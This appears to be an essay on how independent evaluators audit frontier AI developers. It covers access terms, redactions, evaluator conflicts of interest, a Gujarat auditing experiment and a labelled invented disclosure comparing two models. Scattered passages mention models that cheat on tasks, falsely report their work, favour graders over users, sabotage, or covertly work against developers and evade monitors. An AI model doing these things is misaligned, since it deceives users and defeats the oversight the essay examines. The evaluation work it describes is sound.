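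### What Anthropic agreed with METR

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace. According to clauses quoted in a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), the team has roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to the six as they would to colleagues working on alignment risk.

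This should help METR find problems that an ordinary tester would miss. METR's assessments can support or undermine a claim that a Claude model is well aligned, but they can't show that it is better aligned than a model from a company METR hasn't examined in the same way.

Anthropic cannot veto publication, so if METR publishes an assessment that describes no serious misalignment, readers can take this as METR's actual view. If a developer could block a report, the absence of bad news might only mean that it had done so.

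Anthropic can still require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. A redaction could hide the evidence readers need to check METR's judgment. But Anthropic would find it hard to make a bad finding look good this way, because METR can say that something important is missing.

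Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed more clearly how much redaction matters. The report studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories in the October announcement. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

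METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid, and that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can rely on an honest evaluator's conclusion when the hidden evidence points clearly one way, but honest evaluators may disagree about ambiguous evidence, and outsiders can't tell whether a second team would have reached the same verdict.

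Besides METR, Anthropic named the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as outside evaluators in the same announcement. A reader can't tell from the phrase "independent evaluators tested the model" which of them did the work or what that evaluator was free to publish.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each participating company, had each company approve the non-public information it could disclose, and then wrote the public version. This is a sensible way to get secretive rivals into one exercise, but a company that approves more disclosures gives readers more to criticize. Differences between companies in the public text may therefore partly reflect how much each one chose to reveal.

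### What OpenAI agreed with its four assessors

OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organizations. Most of the details below come from statements by OpenAI and the assessors, many of which Mowshowitz (2026) collected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Subject | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
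| Goodfire | Problems in training, studied through the model's internal activity | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers; will also publish some findings |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) to date | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a separate test of OpenAI's monitoring is preliminarily agreed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models and tests |

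Each assessor has a limited scope, partly for the sensible reason that no team of six could examine everything in four months. But even four favorable reports would show only that four parts of OpenAI's work looked good. None of the projects compares OpenAI's models with Claude or Gemini, so none could establish that an OpenAI model is the most aligned.

METR's project gives it broad access within a selected training run. METR can choose what to look for, sample versions of the model from different stages of training, and check whether OpenAI's monitors missed anything. But it can't infer much about runs outside the agreement. If those runs used different training tasks, they may have produced different bad behaviors.

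Apollo Research's terms are the clearest on what OpenAI may remove. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as essential to the pilot.

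A stricter rule applies to conversations with staff. Apollo cannot publish anything based on what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned a failed alignment test that never appeared in a system card, Apollo would have to find the records or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but it couldn't repeat the story. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and mistakes, but it also gives the company some control over the information that is hardest to get from documents.

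OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the principles that OpenAI published in September give a developer time to fix problems before the public hears of them. Security researchers give developers the same chance to fix software flaws, and delay is clearly right for a flaw that criminals could exploit.

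A delay in publishing the outside report matters more for a claim of superiority, because such a claim influences users most at launch. A company can announce that its model is the best aligned, sell it for two months, and fix a fault before the report appears. The fix helps users, but those who chose the model at launch did so without knowing about the fault. The fix can also spoil the evaluator's test if the developer trains on the examples that exposed the fault.

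Goodfire's arrangement provides the least independent evidence of the four. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the work looks a lot like contracting. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. It is awkward for an assessor to work for a company that might buy it, though the refusal suggests Goodfire cares about more than the money. Its research may still make OpenAI's models safer, but that is different from giving outsiders a reason to believe they are safer.

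### Transluce's terms, one at a time

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published unusually full terms for its pilot with OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks there from early December 2026, reviewing the tests OpenAI uses after training to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

Transluce examines the tests directly and the models only indirectly. If OpenAI says that a model rarely deceives users, Transluce may be able to say whether the test behind that claim would catch deception. This could make OpenAI's figures much more believable.

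OpenAI will give Transluce access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' raw reasoning, selected tests, safety documents and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. A developer that selected its best tests could get a favorable review without misrepresenting any of them. Transluce can partly guard against this by requesting more access, and it will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected the conclusions. It can also run some of its own tests on the available models.

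Transluce and its staff are accepting no fee, but OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide devices, infrastructure and desks. Under its 2025 policy, OpenAI offered every assessor compensation, which some declined, and said that payment never depended on the results. Refusing a fee is a stronger safeguard, because an evaluator that needs the income may want to please a client even when the contract guarantees payment. But whoever covers the computing costs can still influence how many trials an evaluator runs, and finding rare failures may take tens of thousands of trials.

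The prospect of future access is harder to remove. Transluce and OpenAI intend to begin a larger assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details. The six weeks end in mid-January, so Transluce may be writing its report on OpenAI while negotiating with OpenAI over the larger assessment, which it very much wants to do. There is no sign that Transluce will soften its findings, but a harsh report could put the larger assessment at risk in a way that a favorable one could not.

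Transluce can send only staff whom OpenAI approves. OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are reasonable concerns when visitors will see unreleased models. But it could also use this power to keep out a persistent critic. Transluce promises to disclose refused requests for access but makes no such promise about rejected staff, so readers might never learn that OpenAI had turned someone away.

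Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, as evaluators can at Anthropic. It will also use AEF-1, a reporting standard for outside evaluations, to document its working conditions.

The most consequential restriction is that Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models. This matters a great deal for how much to trust the developer, though less for the narrow claim that a model is the most aligned one available, since nobody can buy an internal-only model. If OpenAI's tests missed serious deception in its newest internal model, that would be a reason to doubt the same tests' results on released models. Transluce could learn of such a failure and be unable to publish it, unless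 it found a similar one in a released model.

The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce describes as independent. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. People with authority over OpenAI will therefore know if the company advertises a model in a way that contradicts the full report, but customers will find out only if the committee acts or Transluce can show the contradiction using released models alone.

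### The dispute over employee-level access

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on September 12 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and the questions they will investigate, but argues that the program falls short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI linked the program to its commitments under the White House accord on AI and did not mention the pledge.

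In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance.

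An evaluator who already suspects a particular fault can often look for it in transcripts, but an employee can mention a fault the evaluator had never considered. If the company chooses which employees may speak freely, it has some influence over which faults the evaluator thinks to look for, even if everyone who speaks is candid.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive research tools and models.

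"First phase" is a fair description if a second phase follows, and the assessment planned with Transluce for early 2027 will be a good test of that. Standards are indeed missing, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) made the same point in September. But Anthropic gave METR access much closer to an employee's a month before OpenAI's announcement, so missing standards can't fully explain the difference. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned that such programs might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions.

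In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. Gyges also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside.

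Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic published the terms. The lack of a veto answers part of the criticism, since Anthropic can't quietly suppress an assessment. But an AI company that invited an evaluator voluntarily can decline to renew the invitation after an unwelcome report, while a bank can't expel a government examiner for writing one. Social ties are also harder to fix than payments, because the people who know enough to audit a frontier model have often studied, worked or lived alongside the people who build one.

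Money is a smaller problem for METR than for most evaluators. It relies on donations, with commitments of about $71 million raised in the six months to August 2026, and companies give it free model access and computing credits. Accenture helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in their trusting the technology. It and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but a joint investment this large makes it hard to call their relationship arm's-length.

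### What happened when Gujarat changed how it paid auditors

The best experimental evidence on how much these arrangements matter comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and send the results to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants. The researchers worked with the regulator to change the audit system for about half of the plants, chosen at random. Auditors at those plants no longer depended on the plant for work. The researchers assigned them at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors could also earn more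 for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, which are fine particles in smoke. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many auditors had reported readings just below the limit. Even if every plant that failed its audit was over the limit, more than half of those that passed were too, so passing was almost no evidence that a plant complied.

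Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The difference remained when the researchers compared the same auditor's reports under the two systems, so it did not come only from using more honest auditors. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

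The lesson for AI is that professionals who know how to measure something may report it differently depending on who hires and pays them. The experiment also suggests remedies. An independent body could collect fees from all the developers, assign qualified teams to models at random, and have a second team repeat part of the work. It could also secretly include a model with a known fault to see whether the first team reports it, which would serve the same purpose as Gujarat's repeat measurements.

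Other parts of the lesson apply less well to red-teaming. Particulates have a legal limit and a standard measurement method, so the researchers could tell who had reported falsely. But two honest red teams may disagree about whether a model deceived someone, and repeating a test on the same model can give a different result by chance. Bias would therefore be harder to prove and probably easier to get away with.

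Gujarat also had enough auditors to assign them randomly to hundreds of plants, while only a few organizations can test a frontier model thoroughly, and some of those specialize in a single kind of fault. Random assignment could send experts on deception to check for biological weapons. A fairer draw might choose between two teams with the same specialty, where two exist. Developers would also have to agree to a common pool, or a government would have to require one, and Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding this work.

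No one should apply the 59% figure from Gujarat to AI companies. METR and Transluce are nonprofits that publish their conflicts and working conditions, and there is no evidence that they invent results. The Gujarat trial also changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so it can't isolate the effect of any one change. Transluce refused a fee, but that removes only one of the pressures that the Gujarat plants put on their auditors, because OpenAI still chose Transluce and will decide whether to work with it again.

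The fall in pollution may depend most on local conditions. Once auditors reported honestly, plants had a reason to clean up because the regulator could punish them. A critical report on an AI model will change the developer's behavior only if customers, the board or a government respond to it.

### How far reputation protects the findings

Evaluators can reasonably reply that their reputation is most of what they have to offer, and that they would lose it if caught protecting a client. An evaluator known for flattery would soon be useless even to developers, since its praise would convince nobody. By this argument, working with a developer repeatedly encourages honesty, because an evaluator caught being dishonest would lose future work.

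The record of 2026 partly supports the view that evaluators can be candid about the developers they work with. METR told the public that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold, and it disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence from a related report. Apollo Research had already worked with OpenAI on a study showing that, as training goes on, models can increasingly favor their graders' preferences over users' instructions. OpenAI signed a new agreement with Apollo despite that unflattering result. After METR evaluated GPT-5, Sato listed the redactions on LessWrong and said that none of them had affected the conclusions. Readers could not check that assurance, but an evaluator who gives a specific assurance has more to lose if it turns out to be false.

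Reputation keeps evaluators careful only to the extent that people can discover their mistakes. If an evaluator finds no sabotage in a model and someone discovers sabotage six months later, the evaluator can say that the behavior was too rare to catch, or that the developer had since changed the model. Often this will be true, and outsiders can't easily tell bad luck from a lack of effort, so a slightly lenient evaluator's reputation may never suffer.

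Developers may also prefer an evaluator known to be reasonable about redactions and deadlines. An evaluator can usually be both honest with the public and easy for the developer to work with, until the findings are bad. Having several clients reduces this pressure. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so if it offended one, it would still have access to frontier models from the others, but it could no longer compare that company with them.

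An evaluator that works for every developer may also rank their models correctly even if it is too lenient, provided it understates all their faults equally. The ranking becomes unreliable when the evaluator depends on one company more than another, or when one company can redact findings that another would let it publish. METR's published terms at Anthropic and OpenAI already differ in scope, and evaluators can't apply equal leniency to a company that doesn't let them embed.

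An evaluator's reputation does more to prevent biased findings than to prevent selective quotation. METR has a reason to write an accurate report because its reputation depends on it, but that doesn't give Anthropic a reason to quote the unfavorable findings. Someone still has to correct a selective quotation. METR could do so in the case of "not yet by a factor of 2" because it had read the private report and had the right to publish its review. Under OpenAI's 2025 contract terms, an evaluator who noticed the same thing in confidential material would have needed OpenAI's written permission to say so.

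## What would have to be disclosed for a comparison to be believed

Readers can catch a selective quotation only if someone has published the rest of the results. Several groups have proposed what developers and evaluators should publish. Most proposals would help a reader judge a test of one model, but few address claims that one company's model is better than another's.

### What the existing proposals make public

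Kaur's reporting template has 22 fields, and a developer would fill it in once for each model and each kind of harm. The fields include the number of trials and failures, how similar the prompts were, how often the same procedure catches a model known to be unsafe, and how often it wrongly flags an acceptable one. The developer also states the strongest claim that the test supports. If 520 prompts produce no failures, that claim could range from a tenfold reduction in the odds that the model is unsafe to only an upper limit on the failure rate, depending on how rare the failure is. When a failure is too rare for any practical test to detect, the developer has to say so and name the other evidence it is relying on.

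Kaur thinks developers already have the numbers they would need. That seems optimistic for the false alarm rate, since measuring it requires a model the developer can be confident is acceptable. The template includes the smallest difference the test could reliably detect, which matters for any comparison, but a developer can complete every field without testing a rival model.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers who follow it publish the number of questions, the grading method, the safeguards that were on during the test and, where it makes sense, how well people did on the same questions. They also report what result would have changed their conclusion, how long they had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement about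 what the results meant.

Those last items would suit alignment claims well. A note on any disagreement among Anthropic's staff might have explained why the introduction to the Claude Opus 4.5 card was worded more confidently than its alignment chapter. STREAM assesses how fully a developer describes a test, so a weak test described thoroughly could score well. Its main comparison is with human performance, not rival models.

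The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, which Transluce is using for its pilot at OpenAI, covers evaluators' working conditions. If evaluators at two companies documented their conditions in the same way, a reader could at least see whether one team had more freedom than the other.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves:

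| Level | What the auditors do | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Test a model for weeks or a few months and take the company's statements largely on trust | Faults that require sophisticated methods to find; anything the company hides on purpose | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Spend months repeating some of the company's own tests, reading its records and checking that customers get the model they examined | Problems in whatever they didn't sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
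| AAL-3 | Monitor the company for years, with full access to its models, records and relevant staff | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Check continuously, with several independent teams and tests of the computer hardware | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered the top two levels not yet feasible. Some of these researchers work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could get more business if companies took this advice.

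At AAL-2, auditors should be able to tell whether a company has reported its favorable results selectively, which would help anyone reading a launch page. But each audit covers only one company. Two companies could both pass at AAL-2 after entirely different tests, and the audits wouldn't show which had the better model.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has described how its members use outside assessors. Some assessors check the developer's own tests, some apply different methods, and some supply expertise the developer lacks. Readers need to know which of these an assessor did, because an expert who helped a developer design a biology test hasn't confirmed the result. The description doesn't commit members to publishing anything. The Forum acknowledged that a lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare,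 and listed comparison between assessors as future work.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is the proposal that deals most directly with comparison, and it is already in operation. Its database holds about 102,000 published results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. When two or more sources report the same model's score on the same test, the database flags differences above 5% and lists the settings that varied. It also traces each headline score to the exact test, subset and scoring rule behind it. For example, it traces a GPT-5 score of 0.994 on "MATH" to accuracy on the advanced part of the MATH-500 benchmark, as listed by Artificial Analysis. A claim that a model is the "most aligned" would need to be traceable to its tests and scoring rules in the same way.

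Reuel and colleagues also measured how much information is missing from current reports:

- For 96.5% of results, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing.
- For tests of agents, the test plan and the limits on the agent were missing every time.
- Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark.
- Where several organizations had reported the same measure, 94 of 181 sets of scores differed by more than 5%.
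- For 180 pairs that both the developer and an outsider had reported, developers gave none of the basic settings, and outsiders gave 16.6% of them on average.

Some of those differences in scores are probably due to chance, since the 5% threshold ignores sample size. A developer may also have described its settings somewhere that the database doesn't cover. Even so, a reader who found two companies' scores in this record usually couldn't tell whether the tests were alike, and fixing that would require new tests.

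The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published guidance on evaluations in July but left red-team testing out of its scope.

### What a claim to be "most aligned" requires

A developer that calls its model the most aligned available needs evidence about every rival. It should list the models it tested, with their versions, settings and test dates, and name the ones it left out. It can't quietly drop the strongest rival if it publishes its selection rule before testing starts. It also has to run new tests on the rivals. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies have sometimes compared their models' capabilities with competitors' outdated scores.

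All the models need to be tested under the same protocol, with the same number of attack attempts, the same safeguards on or off, and a judge whose errors on each model are known. The evaluator also needs equal access to every model. Otherwise, the ranking should rest only on tests the evaluator could run on all of them.

The developer should choose its measures, and decide how much each one counts, before anyone sees a result. Otherwise, two companies with equally good models could usually each find and advertise a test that its own model won. Kaur recommends publishing the plan in advance, as medical researchers do. In Reuel and colleagues' database, the field for a link to such a plan was empty for every benchmark.

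No single weighting of the scores will suit every customer, so the developer should also publish each score separately and say how much the weighting could change before another model ranked first.

The test questions should be private, and someone other than the competitors should write and keep them. A developer that writes its own test knows what the test measures and may train its model on similar situations without intending to cheat.

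Before testing starts, the developer also has to commit to publishing every result, including those from measures on which its model lost, tests it abandoned, and earlier versions of the model that took the same tests. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. A developer may only be hiding that its model came second, but its claim to have the most aligned model would still be false.

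Readers also need to know who chose the evaluator, who paid, and who could edit the report. A redaction that hardly affects the verdict on one model can still change a ranking. If an evaluator finds four serious faults in one model and five in its rival, redacting two of the rival's faults reverses their ranking. The evaluator should say whether the redactions could affect the comparison, not just whether they affect its conclusions about each model.

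Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund for evaluators, like the one that paid auditors in Gujarat, and that the Frontier Model Forum provide the first money. Evaluators would then have less reason to favor one company over another.

A ranking also needs to state when it stops being valid. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Under that rule, a claim that a model is the most aligned available would lapse whenever a competitor released or changed a model.

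### A specimen disclosure

Suppose a company called Northfield wants to advertise its model, Alder 3, as better aligned than Birch 2, which is made by a competitor called Easton. The companies, models and results are invented. This is what an honest disclosure might look like:

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Models | Alder 3 and Birch 2 as sold to the public, on standard settings, with their usual filters on |
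| Models left out | All others, because the evaluator had money to test only two |
| Evaluator | A nonprofit, which Northfield chose; it wrote and ran the tests |
| Money | Northfield paid the computing costs; the evaluator took no fee and has no other ties to either company |
| Dates | The evaluator published its plan on October 5, 2026, and ran the tests from November 2 to 13 |
| Access | Public service only, for both models; no view of their reasoning or internal activity |
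| Tasks | 4,000 office and coding tasks per model for each measure, drawn at random from a private pool; one run of each, and one attack per task in the hijacking test |
| Similar tasks | Families of five with a correlation of 0.05, so 4,000 tasks are worth about 3,333 unrelated ones |
| Sensitivity | About an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 2% |
| Scoring | A program checked files and logs, and people reviewed every failure it flagged; it caught 97 of 100 planted failures in Alder's runs and 96 of 100 in Birch's |
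| Test awareness | Alder mentioned possible testing in 6% of runs and Birch in 5%; unspoken awareness is unknown |
| Weights | Cheating 50%, false reports 30%, hijacking 20%, as fixed in the October plan |
| Changes to the plan | The evaluator dropped a fourth measure, over-refusal, because the scoring program failed its check |
| Withheld details | The tasks and attacks; a government institute has read them and confirms this description |
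| Redactions | None; both companies saw the draft and could correct facts only |
| Expiry | When either company changes its model, or on February 28, 2027, if neither does |

The results would follow in a second table. The last column subtracts Alder's rate from Birch's, so a positive number favors Alder.

| Measure | Alder 3 | Birch 2 | Difference in percentage points, with range |
|---|---|---|---|
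| Cheated on the task | 40 runs (1.0%) | 84 runs (2.1%) | 1.1 (0.4 to 1.8) |
| Reported its work falsely | 60 runs (1.5%) | 68 runs (1.7%) | 0.2 (−0.5 to 0.9) |
| Obeyed a hidden instruction | 120 runs (3.0%) | 72 runs (1.8%) | −1.2 (−2.1 to −0.3) |
| Weighted score | 1.55 | 1.92 | 0.37 (−0.01 to 0.75) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals that account for some tasks being similar. The intervals for the three separate measures are slightly wider than usual to correct for making three comparisons.

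Alder has the better weighted score, but the range for the difference just includes zero, so Northfield can't claim an overall win. If the evaluator had treated all 4,000 tasks as unrelated, the range would have been 0.03 to 0.71, and Northfield could have claimed a win. Readers couldn't have seen the problem unless the evaluator disclosed the correlation within task families.

The choice of weights matters even more. With equal weights, the models score almost the same, at 1.83 for Alder and 1.87 for Birch. Birch ranks ahead if hijacking gets more than about 39% of the weight and the other two measures split the rest in the same proportions as before.

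In place of "most aligned", the disclosure would permit this sentence:

> In an outside evaluator's tests in November 2026, Alder 3 cheated less often than Birch 2 (1.0% of tasks against 2.1%) but obeyed hidden instructions more often (3.0% against 1.8%). The tests showed no clear difference in false reports.

Northfield's marketing staff would probably want to stop after the first pair of numbers, which would be accurate but would leave out the only measure on which Alder clearly lost. The sentence doesn't use the word "aligned" because the three measures cover only part of alignment, and the testers never saw how either model behaves without its filters. If Alder had clearly won on all three, Northfield could have said so, but Alder would still have beaten only one rival.

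The ranges may be the easiest part of the specimen for companies to adopt. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), says that almost all evaluations should include them. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% range of 74% to 89%. A second model that answers 87 correctly may therefore be no better. Two models' ranges can overlap slightly even when the difference between them is too large to be chance, so publishing a range for the difference itself is safer.

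### Training on the test, dangerous details and unwilling rivals

Publishing a test's questions can ruin it, because they may end up in the next model's training data. ISED recommends keeping some questions private and comparing a model's results on the private and public parts. It thinks evaluators would have to withhold a large share, because a developer can use the public questions to generate thousands of similar ones for training. Kaur wants independent bodies to keep collections of private questions.

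Keeping the test questions secret makes it harder for readers to check that the test measures what the evaluator says it does. The evaluator can partly make up for this by explaining how it wrote and checked the questions and by publishing a few invented examples. It could also release all the questions once it stops using them.

A developer can see even a private test if the evaluator runs it on the developer's computers. In the specimen, Northfield and Easton could each have recorded 12,000 tasks. Brundage and colleagues recommend secure test environments that the company can't observe. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but as of January 2026 only on small models that weren't in commercial use. Until it works on full-sized models, evaluators will need to write new tasks for each round, and can mix in some old ones as a check. If a model fails on 1% of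 the old tasks and 3% of equally difficult new ones, its developer has probably trained on the old ones, deliberately or not.

Some details could also help criminals. ISED proposes giving different audiences different amounts of information. Suppose testers find a way to make one of two models explain how to produce a nerve agent. The public could learn how often the attack worked on each model, how many tries it took and, in general terms, how the testers ran the test. A government institute could receive the method under suitable controls, and the developer would get the exact prompts to fix the fault. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that an independent body with access to the withheld details add a statement to the public report.

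A developer that is told privately about a fault early on can fix it and then present the fixed model as the one the evaluator tested. Both companies should therefore receive their findings at the same time, and the report should give results for the versions tested. It can note separately that a developer has since fixed a fault.

Safety concerns can't justify withholding everything. An attacker gains nothing useful from knowing which rival models were tested, how large the sample was or who paid for the testing. Most tests of cheating and false reporting are much less sensitive than tests involving weapons, so a developer that ranks models on honesty has little safety reason to withhold its results.

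The hardest objection to answer is that competitors won't cooperate. Anthropic can't make OpenAI hand over an unreleased model on terms Anthropic wrote, and OpenAI would have good reason to refuse. But outsiders can run some tests on public products without special access, as the evaluator does in the specimen. These tests reveal less about the models, but they treat both companies the same way.

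*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that companies give outside groups the tests they now keep to themselves. The groups would run these tests on many companies' models and keep the questions private. A company's test may still favor its own models. But if Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each supplied a test and the same model came first on all three, that would be much more convincing than a win on its maker's test alone.

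Cost is another obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate that auditing six companies would cost $1.8 million to $3.6 million at AAL-1 and at least $6 million at AAL-2, though they call these figures very uncertain. The leading developers can afford this, but a small developer with an unusually well-behaved model might not be able to prove that the model was the best.

If a rival refuses to take part, the developer should say so and limit its claim to the models it could test, without counting the refusal as a defeat for the rival. This rule lets any company block a competitor's claim to have the most aligned model by staying out, which is unfair to a developer whose model is the most aligned. But nobody can know that it is while a serious rival remains untested, and the developer can still publish the narrower claim.

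ISED also warns that rigid reporting rules can encourage companies to game them. A company that knew the specimen's three measures a year ahead could improve on those and neglect everything else. The evaluator could reduce this risk by changing some measures each year, as long as it published the new plan before testing.

### Who could insist on disclosure

On September 29, 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), signatories should have internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team to check that the controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls, and a board committee should oversee the whole process.

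The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

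The auditors will check whether each company's controls work. A favorable report would support a claim that the company can detect and correct misbehavior, but its model may still misbehave more than its rivals' models do. The auditors report to a board committee, so customers may not see what they find. Still, all six companies will hire auditors at about the same time, and Mascellino notes that the companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They could use those meetings to agree on a few shared tests, which would make their models easier to compare.

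US advertising law applies more directly to the wording of a claim. The Federal Trade Commission expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. If an advertisement cites a particular kind of support, such as independent tests, the company must have it. How much other evidence is reasonable depends on the product and the claim, the harm if the claim is false, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field would consider enough.

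A developer that advertised its model as "proven by outside testing to be the most aligned" would need outside tests that showed this. A test that measured only resistance to prompt injection wouldn't be enough.

The rule is harder to apply to vaguer wording. Advertisers don't need evidence for general praise that customers wouldn't take as a statement of fact, and a developer could argue that "best aligned" is praise of this kind. Adding "we suspect" makes a claim sound more like an opinion, but doesn't necessarily excuse a company that has no evidence. "Best scores of any model to date" on a named audit is a factual claim, so the company should have the scores to support it.

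The rule requires a company to have evidence for a claim before advertising it, but not to publish that evidence. The commission can demand to see it when investigating the claim. Customers can only ask for a disclosure like Northfield's before they buy, though a large customer could make one a condition of the contract.
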